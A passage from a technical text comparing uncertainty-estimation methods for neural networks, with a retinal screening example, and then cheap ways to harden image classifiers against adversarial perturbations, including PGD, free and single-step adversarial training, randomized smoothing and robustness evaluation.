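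*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several predictions from one network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In 2016, Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and averaging many runs on the same photograph. The variation between runs indicates the epistemic uncertainty. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, used 50 runs with 30% of the units off, while others use only 10 or 20 runs.

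A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, usually five, that a developer trains separately from different random starting weights. Each network reaches a different solution, but they tend to agree on familiar cases, where the training data constrained them all, and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. The developer averages their predictions. The method takes hardly any expertise, since the developer only has to rerun the same training program with a new random seed, but it multiplies the computing, memory and storage by the number of networks. Most of the benefit comes from the first five.

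*Mean-field variational inference* gives each weight a bell curve instead of a single value, so that training has to learn both a centre and a width. It looks for the set of curves, *q*, that maximises

(average of log *p*(data | *w*), with weights *w* drawn from *q*) − KL(*q*, prior).

The first term rewards curves whose weights explain the training data. KL measures how far *q* is from the prior, which is the developer's assumption about the weights before seeing any data. "Mean-field" means that the curves are independent of one another, which ignores that a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. For each prediction, the user draws several sets of weights and averages the results. The method doubles the number of values the network must learn, and the developer has to choose a prior and get more delicate training to work.

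*The last-layer Laplace approximation* starts from a finished network and treats only its last layer as uncertain. It measures how steeply the training error rises when the last layer's weights move away from their trained values. If a small change makes the error much worse, the data determine that weight closely. If the error barely changes, many values of the weight are plausible. The method turns this into a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights *w*\*, whose spread is the inverse of a matrix *C* that records the steepness and the prior:

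*w* ~ Normal(*w*\*, *C*⁻¹).

*When should we trust the annotation?* estimated this from 200 batches of training data and then drew 50 sets of last-layer weights per prediction. This takes much less computation than 50 runs with dropout, because the layers before the last one need to run only once. The matrix can still require too many resources, so *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used a simplified version, which ignores how weights interact, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the earlier layers are reliable. If they convert a picture of a cat into something resembling a healthy retina, the last layer cannot detect the error.

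*Single-pass methods* try to recognise unfamiliar cases with one run of one network. In Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the developer trains the network under a constraint that stops very different images from ending up with similar internal features. The developer then models where the features of each class of training images lie. A new photograph whose features are far from every class is probably unfamiliar, while the entropy of the network's prediction measures how ambiguous a photograph is. The method doesn't work fully on a finished network because the constraint has to be applied during training. A simpler method needs no constraint and uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a photograph's features in a finished network are from those of each known class.

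### What each method costs

The table compares each method with training and running one ordinary network. The expertise entries are judgements based on how many choices each method leaves to its user.

| Method | Extra training | Extra cost per prediction | Expertise | Works on a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None, but needs held-out labelled cases | Almost none | Low | Yes |
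| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | 10 to 50 runs instead of 1 | Low to moderate | Yes, if it has dropout layers |
| Deep ensemble of five | Four more networks | 5 runs instead of 1 | Low | Only by training more networks |
| Mean-field variational inference | About double | One run per set of weights | High | No |
| Last-layer Laplace | Partial or full pass over the training data | Small | Moderate | Yes |
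| Single-pass methods | Small | Almost none | Moderate to high | Usually not |

These methods need different kinds of access. Temperature scaling needs only the network's outputs and some labelled cases. Dropout requires a copy of the network that the user can run and alter, and the Laplace method usually requires the training data as well. Free software now includes most of these methods, so users have less to program, but they still have to choose and test a method.

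Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods on calibration and detection of unfamiliar data. Deep ensembles get top ratings on both. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference are in the middle, and last-layer Laplace is near the bottom for detecting unfamiliar data. Single-pass methods that measure distance in feature space match ensembles at detecting unfamiliar data with about a fifth of the computation. However, these ratings combine studies that used different networks and datasets, and the high rating for single-pass methods relies mainly on the paper that introduced Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. Later work found that such methods are sensitive to the network's design and training, so a practitioner can't count on getting the same result.

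### Conformal prediction

Unlike these six methods, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. It works on top of any model, including one whose uncertainty estimates are poor.

The user sets aside *n* labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on, and picks a permitted error rate α. Then:

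1. For each calibration case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary. The threshold is the *k*th smallest score.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose a clinic has 999 calibration cases and permits 10% error. Then *k* = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, and the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, each set includes every retinopathy grade to which the network gives a probability of at least 15%. For a clear photograph, where the network gives grade 0 a probability of 97%, the set contains only grade 0. For a doubtful one, with 30% for grade 1, 50% for grade 2 and 17% for grade 3, the set contains all three. Patients need a specialist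 from grade 2 upwards, so this set doesn't settle whether to refer the patient, and the clinic should send the photograph to a doctor.

The proof compares the new patient's score for the correct answer with the 999 others. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. (Ties only make the guarantee more cautious.) The set contains the correct answer whenever the new score is among the 900 smallest, and the chance of that is 90%. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model's sets are so large that they are of little use.

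The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples and over patients. Coverage at a particular clinic may therefore be below 90%. With 999 calibration cases, it will usually be between 88% and 92%, and with 99 cases between about 84% and 96%. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If 19.2% of patients are diseased, as in the American retinal photographs, the sets could contain the correct answer for 98% of healthy patients and only 56% of diseased ones and still reach 90% overall. A clinic can prevent this by calibrating separately on healthy and diseased patients, but it needs enough diseased patients in each sample.

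Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new data are no longer exchangeable with the old. If a clinic's new camera produces images on which the network does worse, the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones, and more than 10% of them will be above the old threshold without the procedure alerting the clinic.

The retinal benchmark from 2022 gives an idea of the size of the problem. Its Monte Carlo dropout network was 90.9% accurate at deciding whether patients in American photographs needed a specialist. On a yes-or-no question, a score below 0.5 means that the network favours the correct answer. About 908 of 999 American calibration cases would therefore score below 0.5, so the threshold, which is the 900th smallest score, would also be below 0.5. The set could then contain only the answer that the network favours, or nothing, so it could not be right more often than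 the network. On Indian photographs the network was right 86.8% of the time, so the clinic would believe that it had 90% coverage when it had at most 86.8%.

That gap is not disastrous, but it could easily be larger for another network or another country. The remedy is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new setting. This takes almost no computing time and requires no access to the model's weights, so the main barrier is finding someone qualified to label the cases.

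### An expensive approximation to the Bayesian ideal

Most of the methods above are attempts to approximate a calculation that is too expensive to do exactly. In the Bayesian ideal, a developer considers every possible setting of the weights, works out how plausible each one is given the training data and the prior, and averages all their predictions in proportion to their plausibility:

*p*(answer | photograph, data) = ∫ *p*(answer | photograph, *w*) *p*(*w* | data) d*w*.

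The distribution *p*(*w* | data) is called the posterior. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with many weights, so for years researchers compared approximations without knowing how close any of them was to the exact result.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) got much closer to the true posterior than anyone before by disregarding how much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each setting of the weights as a point in a landscape where more plausible settings lie lower. The algorithm simulates a ball rolling through this landscape, records where it ends up, gives it a new push and repeats. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it visits settings in proportion to their plausibility.

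Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. The team ran this on 512 of Google's specialised processors and kept 720 samples. This was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred. The method is impractical for a clinic, and the team recommends it only as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

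They also tested methods that add noise to ordinary training, so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one. Developers save copies of the model during training and average their predictions. The table gives each method's accuracy on normal images and on corrupted ones (with added noise or blur, for example), and how often its answer matched the reference method's.

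| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Same answer as reference, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Noisy training, basic version | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Noisy training with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

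The 94.0% comes from comparing one long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with two others, so it is roughly the best result to expect from a method that uses less compute. A version of noisy training came closest, with 92.7%. It carries some speed over from one step to the next, and its step size rises and falls in cycles. The ensemble reached 91.5%, well ahead of variational inference, even though many researchers regard variational inference, but not ensembles, as Bayesian.

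Even the lighter methods in this comparison used a lot of compute. The ensemble had 50 networks, where most people use five, and the basic noisy method made 10,000 passes through the data. The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, the methods that someone with an already trained network would be most likely to try.

### Why the near-exact method failed on corrupted images

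Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate method on normal images. Surprisingly, on corrupted images (the right-hand column of the table) it was no more accurate than a single ordinary network and less accurate than all the approximations that take little compute. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The reason is easiest to see in images of handwritten digits. Their corners are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A weight attached to a corner pixel always multiplies zero in training, so it never affects a prediction and the data provide no evidence about its value. The Bayesian ideal therefore leaves the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior, and each sample from the posterior has a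 random value for it. This does no harm until someone adds noise to an image and the corners are no longer black. The random weights then multiply nonzero values, and the results disrupt the layers that follow.

Ordinary training avoids this problem almost by accident. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight that does nothing useful towards zero, so the network ignores the corners whether they are black or not. An ensemble benefits in the same way because it consists of ordinary networks. Black corners are the simplest example of the problem, which arises whenever some combination of pixels never varies in the training data. Such combinations are common in photographs.

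The poor results came at least partly from the prior, so they don't show that Bayesian averaging is bad in principle. The prior treated useless weights as if they could have any moderate value, and results on corrupted images improved when the team replaced it with one that keeps such weights small. But a practitioner has to know to use a different prior. A closer approximation to the Bayesian ideal isn't necessarily safer when conditions change, so even a method with a strong theoretical basis needs to be tested under shift.

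Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar images, even though it classified corrupted ones badly. When Izmailov and colleagues mixed photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 test, its confidence separated the two kinds with an AUC of 88.1%, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one ordinary network, achieved 99.1%. On images more similar to the training data, its lead over Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was much smaller (88.2% against 85.7%). If the task is only to reject pictures that don't belong, a method designed for that purpose can beat a general one that needs far more compute.

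### Is dropout too crude?

Many researchers object to Monte Carlo dropout because it approximates the posterior poorly. According to *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), it is unlikely ever to converge to the true posterior. The runs all come from a single trained network, so they tend to agree too much about cases far from the training data. The size of the disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose to make training work well rather than to measure uncertainty. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% may make the network appear less sure of everything, even though it has seen the same data.

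*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) offers a partial reply. It regards dropout as a good baseline because it is simple and works with almost any network, but acknowledges that ensembles tend to give better estimates. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results suggest a better reply. If the method closest to the true posterior can be the least accurate on corrupted images, being far from the posterior is not in itself a reason to reject dropout. Dropout should be judged by whether it finds the model's mistakes, which it did on American retinal photographs.

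This reply refutes the theoretical objection, but dropout has also done badly in some tests. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) compared methods on labelling every pixel of a street scene. When the network labelled only the 80% of pixels it was surest about, it got 1.20% of them wrong without dropout at test time and 1.72% with it. An ensemble of four networks got 0.93% wrong. Dropout did improve the detection of unfamiliar objects, raising the AUC from 81.3% to 83.2%. A practitioner who wanted to refer doubtful cases would have been better off without dropout, and would have needed a tenth of the computation. On balance, dropout is worth trying where the network already supports it, but worth deploying only after a check shows that it beats the plain network on local cases.

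### Can one larger model replace an ensemble?

The objection to ensembles is that their success comes from their size. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks large enough to be equally accurate. They found that a larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to shifts in the data. Disagreement among an ensemble's members did not contribute meaningfully to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. An ensemble's performance on such data depended mostly on how accurate it was on familiar data.

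Gillis and Trappenberg describe a mathematical result that defenders of ensembles can cite. An ensemble's expected error, measured by the log of its predicted probabilities, equals two terms for its members' errors minus a term for their diversity. More diversity therefore reduces the error if the other terms stay the same, but they rarely do, because changes that make networks more different often make them individually worse. The result is compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding.

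The practical reply is more persuasive, although it concerns convenience more than quality. A team with one modest graphics card can train five small networks one after another, but a network several times as large may not fit in the card's memory. Someone also has to design the larger network and get it to train properly, while an ensemble only requires training the same small network repeatedly. A single network with fixed weights also makes only one prediction per case, so it cannot provide the split into *A* and *E* without another method.

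These advantages disappear if a suitable larger network is already available to download. In that case the objection is probably right, and a practitioner should try the larger network before training five smaller ones. Ensembles make the most sense for specialised tasks, where no one has published a larger network and the team must do its own training anyway.

### Which method to try first

Recent comparisons favour trying temperature scaling first. Lafage and colleagues tested it with a modern transformer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Suppose each system is given 1,000 photographs and refers the 200 it is least certain about. On the other 800, the network would make 78 mistakes with or without temperature scaling, and an ensemble of three networks would make 68. The ensemble refers or avoids ten more mistakes, but it takes three times the training and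 three times the computing per prediction.

Temperature scaling made no difference to that count because it hardly changes which cases are the most uncertain. It does make the probabilities more accurate. The plain network in this test was already well calibrated, but the ensemble was not. Averaging several networks tends to pull probabilities away from 0 and 100%, which can leave an ensemble less confident than it should be. After temperature scaling, the ensemble was as well calibrated as the plain network. Temperature scaling is therefore worth adding to an ensemble, although in this test it slightly reduced the ability to detect unfamiliar images.

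A medical competition favoured temperature scaling more clearly. In *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026), teams wrote programs to outline damaged heart muscle on scans, and one that used temperature scaling clearly beat those that used ensembles on the uncertainty score. The organisers suggest two reasons. Most teams trained similar networks on the same small and fairly uniform dataset, so the networks in an ensemble made similar predictions. Most of the uncertainty was also aleatoric, because even a well-trained network cannot clearly separate the types of damaged tissue. In addition, the scoring rule rewards calibration, which temperature scaling adjusts. The teams' entries differed in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but the conditions match those of many hospitals with small datasets.

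Methods that imitate an ensemble with less compute have a mixed record. Packed ensembles fit several small networks inside one. On street scenes they performed about as well as a single network at choosing which pixels to classify, but on ImageNet they did worse, making 87 mistakes compared with the single network's 78. BatchEnsemble, which gives each member a small variation on shared weights, was the least accurate method on street scenes. Other researchers have found that its members are nearly identical, which would explain why averaging them helps so little.

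Temperature scaling is least reliable under distribution shift. It corrects average confidence on cases like those in the calibration sample, but it does not help the network recognise cases unlike them. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong when conditions change, so a clinic should fit the temperature to its own patients rather than accept the developer's value. A few hundred graded photographs are probably enough, since there is only one number to estimate. The clinic can use the same photographs to measure how many mistakes remain at each referral rate.

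If too many remain, the clinic needs a better ranking of its cases, which temperature scaling cannot provide. A deep ensemble is the safest next step for a team that can train its own networks. A team that can't should test dropout or a larger downloaded network against the plain one. If the main worry is pictures of the wrong kind, such as those from a badly aimed camera, the Mahalanobis distance addresses it directly and takes little extra work. Networks that write text need different measures, because two sentences with different words can give the same answer.

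## Hardening a model against deliberate attack on a small budget

Uncertainty estimates help with mistakes that no one deliberately causes, but an attacker can search for inputs on which a network is both wrong and confident. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network that classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, it classified none of them correctly. The standard defence is to train on attacked images, which can require about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

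### Stating the threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. For images, researchers usually let the attacker alter every pixel but limit the size of the alteration, δ. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value. An ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. Researchers rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write a limit of 8 levels as ε = 8/255. Under an ℓ₂ limit of 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

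A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A team that builds on a published network should plan for a white-box attacker, because anyone can download the same network.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder. Accuracy under one kind of attack therefore can't be compared with accuracy under the other. All the results below are for untargeted attacks.

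Researchers use these limits for convenience. A real attacker might rotate a photograph or put tape on a road sign, and a network that withstands small changes to every pixel may not withstand either.

### Adversarial training

The defender first needs an attack to train against. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, which measures how the error would change if each colour value rose slightly. PGD starts from a random δ within the limit and repeats this step:

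δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient), −ε, ε).

Each step moves every colour value by α in the direction that increases the error, then clips any value that exceeds the limit back to the limit.

Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

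min over *w* of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ* + δ; *w*), *yᵢ*) ].

Here *f* is the network with weights *w*, *yᵢ* is the correct answer for image *xᵢ*, and ℓ is the error. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each image, and in the outer problem, the defender looks for weights that keep the resulting error as low as possible. The worst case changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that training on the worst-case images solves the outer problem. Madry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case error. The theorem assumes that the attack has found the worst case, and a weak attack may not.

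Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, because both run the image through the network and then work backwards to get a gradient. With ten attack steps, one update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations more exactly and found a ninefold increase. Attack steps take somewhat less computation than full updates because they don't need a gradient for the weights.

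On CIFAR-10, training against seven-step attacks took about four days on one Titan X graphics card. Shafahi and colleagues note that an earlier team used 128 graphics processors to train a robust network on ImageNet against thirty-step attacks, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Getting the attack almost for free

Ordinary training already works backwards through the network to find the gradient for the weights, and the same pass can produce the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses both:

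1. Take a batch of images and add the current δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the weights with one gradient and δ with the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch *m* times, then carry δ over to the next batch.

To keep the total computation the same, the developer divides the number of passes through the dataset by *m*. With *m* = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary network and 5,418 for seven-step adversarial training. The free network correctly classified 46.3% of test images after an attack (its robust accuracy), slightly more than the 45.5% achieved with seven-step training.

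On ImageNet, the team trained a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 graphics processors. With *m* = 4 and a limit of 2/255, the network reached 43.4% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy (on unaltered images) was 64.4%, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training.

Free training gives somewhat less protection than conventional training on harder problems. At a limit of 4/255, conventional training with two attack steps reached 64.1% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 60.2% and 31.8% for free training, but took about three and a half times as long. A larger network with free training nearly closed the gap, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one. Researchers still use free training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

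### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a much older and weaker single-step attack. Researchers had dismissed it as a basis for training because networks trained on it withstood single-step attacks but failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting from a random δ within the limit, taking one step of 1.25 ε and clipping the result. Each update then needs two gradient computations. They also borrowed two general techniques to speed up training: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of each weight update) that rises and then falls.

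The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues used a large network. Wong and colleagues used a smaller one on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming, and tested it with a slightly stronger attack.

| Training method | Study | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shafahi | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Free, *m* = 8 | Shafahi | 785 | 86.0% | 46.3% |
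| Seven-step PGD | Shafahi | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| Single-step, random start | Wong | 12 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Free, *m* = 8, with speed-ups | Wong | 21 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| Seven-step PGD, with speed-ups | Wong | 69 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

In Wong and colleagues' results, PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust than single-step training, so the results don't quite support their conclusion that single-step training is as effective. The general speed-ups saved far more time than switching to the weaker single-step attack. Reaching about 45% robust accuracy on the RTX 2080 Ti took 4,966 minutes with the original seven-step program, 17.5 minutes with seven-step training that used the speed-ups and the smaller network, and 6.3 minutes with single-step training.

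The time saved matters more on large datasets. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, while free training took 52. Both methods reached 43% robust accuracy, but single-step training had a clean accuracy of 60.9%, about 3.5 points lower than free training.

Single-step training can also fail without warning: robust accuracy against PGD drops to zero, often quickly, while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. When they started from δ = 0 instead of a random δ, the finished network had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have preferred it to the working network in the table. The network had learned to resist the one-step attack without learning to classify altered images.

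Wong and colleagues suggest that the random start helps because it exposes the network to changes of every size up to the limit, whereas a single step from zero nearly always changes each value by exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this variety is not crucial and that the random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average. A single step relies on a straight-line approximation of the error, which is more accurate over a short distance. This explanation fits the results at larger limits, where the random start is no longer enough. At 16/255, single-step training reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step training.

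The simplest safeguard is to run a multi-step attack on a small batch of images throughout training and stop as soon as robust accuracy collapses. This preserved 38.9% robust accuracy in the δ = 0 network, but stopping early limited its clean accuracy to 71.1%. Newer methods still have to overcome collapse, so *SORA* (2026) includes single-step training as a baseline.

Seven-step training with the speed-ups is probably the better choice for a small team working with a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. It takes about an hour longer and gives better protection with less risk of collapse. Single-step and free training make more sense when seven-step training would take weeks.

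The team should first decide whether it faces an attacker. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network made about 50 mistakes on 1,000 unaltered images, while the free-trained one made about 140. A clinic whose photographs come straight from its own camera could easily lose more from those extra mistakes than it gains in protection.

### A guarantee from random noise

With adversarial training, a developer can show only that particular attacks failed. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee and works with any classifier. Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every colour value.

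Let *p*₁ be a lower bound on how often the classifier returns its most common answer under this noise, and *p*₂ an upper bound on how often it returns any other. No change to the image with an ℓ₂ size below

*R* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can alter the smoothed answer. *R* is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so it turns 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28.

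Suppose σ is 0.5 and the top answer has a lower bound of 90%. The other answers together have at most 10%, so *p*₂ does too, and Φ⁻¹(10%) is −1.28. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes using 1 − *p*₁ to bound *p*₂ as simpler but a bit loose. If the runner-up had at most 2%, the radius would be 0.83.

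The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. When the attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*, the top answer's share falls from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, so the share falls from 90% to 50%. Any smaller shift leaves the top answer in the majority, and every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well.

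A radius of 0.64 would cover a change of about 163 levels to one colour value, or 16 levels to each of 100. If the attacker spreads the change over all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet image, the radius covers less than half a level for each. The radius guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

### Borrowing a denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided any training by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Developers train such models on images with known amounts of added noise, which is also what smoothing requires. For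 each noisy copy, the procedure is:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the stage *t* of the diffusion model's noise schedule where (1 − α*ₜ*)/α*ₜ* = σ². The number α*ₜ* fixes how much of the original image remains at that stage.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α*ₜ* so that it looks like the images the model trained on.
4. Run the denoiser once.
5. Pass the result to the classifier and record its answer.

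These diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a team has to halve the radius at the end. This step is easy to forget, and a team that skipped it would claim double the protection it had.

Running the denoiser once usually works better than running it in the many small steps used to generate images. Each of those steps introduces fresh noise, and the model then adds sharp details that may belong to another class. A more advanced sampler avoids this but runs the denoiser 35 times. At σ = 0.5, that sampler improved accuracy from 71.6% to 73.1% with a strong classifier and from 64.0% to 73.0% with a weaker one.

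The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Certified radius (ℓ₂) | Cohen and colleagues | Best specially trained method | Borrowed denoiser and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
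| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues say they beat every earlier method up to a radius of 2, but their figures support this only up to 1. At large radii the noise is so heavy that the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the input. Still, two downloaded networks set a record at small radii without any training. That is about as good a result as a team without compute could hope for. *DiffSmooth* (2023) later added a second round of smoothing after the denoiser and beat eight baselines.

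Both networks have to suit the task. The ImageNet denoiser had 552 million weights and the classifier 305 million, and other people had paid to train them. A clinic may not find a diffusion model trained on retinal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the team also tested a classifier trained only on that dataset, which reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Briefly fine-tuning it on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8%, about the same as that of a stronger classifier trained on far more data. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) points out, the original work considered only classification, so its figures don't apply to tasks such as outlining a lesion.

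### What a certificate costs

The formula needs a reliable lower bound on *p*₁, which the user can get only by classifying many noisy copies of the image. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies a second on an A100, a data-centre processor, so one certificate took about two minutes and certifying all 10,000 test images would take two weeks.

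The reported time for ImageNet is 1.5 seconds per image, which would mean about four hours per certificate. If the 1.5 seconds is for a batch of 32, each certificate would take about eight minutes.

Using fewer copies is faster but proves less. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) warns that cutting the number of copies for every image shrinks the radius unpredictably. Even if all 100 copies get the same answer, they establish only that *p*₁ is above 93%, at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to at most 0.75, compared with 1.60 for 10,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000.

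A team can certify only a sample of test images to estimate how robust the system is, and in daily use take a majority vote over perhaps ten noisy copies of each image. Each prediction still requires running two large networks ten times, and the vote occasionally differs from the true smoothed answer.

The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy. On an ImageNet image, a change of 2/255 to every colour value has an ℓ₂ size of about 3. At that radius the best certified accuracy in the table is 23.4%, while adversarial training reached 43% against actual attacks limited to 2/255. The comparison slightly understates smoothing's robustness, because its guarantee also covers larger changes to fewer pixels. But a practitioner who cares mainly about faint changes across the whole image would get higher measured accuracy from adversarial training, though without any proof that a better attack won't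 lower it.

### Detecting false robustness

Many published defences have failed against stronger attacks. Shafahi and colleagues mention three ImageNet defences whose accuracy later fell below 1% at a limit of 2/255. Often the defence had only hidden the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. If a network's error surface is flat or jagged around an image, the gradient gives PGD no useful direction, even though a harmful change exists nearby.

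Some checks are easy to run. Adding attack steps or random restarts should eventually stop lowering the accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet network kept its accuracy of 43.4% when they increased the attack from 50 steps to 100. An attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does, and if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. For very small networks, a solver can calculate the exact robustness. Wong and colleagues used one on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and verified that the network was robust on 96.8% of images after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Single-step training can therefore provide real protection when it doesn't collapse.

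AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, including both white-box and black-box ones, that saves a team from choosing and tuning its own. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Francesco Croce and colleagues, uses it to score more than 120 models under fixed threat models. When Croce's group applied AutoAttack to published defences in an earlier large study, nearly all were less robust than their developers had reported. For networks that really are robust, AutoAttack lowers the robustness score only slightly, by about one point compared with a 40-step PGD attack, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

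Developers can end up designing defences to pass a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. Designing such an attack takes a lot of expertise, unlike running AutoAttack. A good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that an unusual defence is robust, so a small team is safer using a standard method that specialists have already tried to break.

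### Can a small team match the best results?

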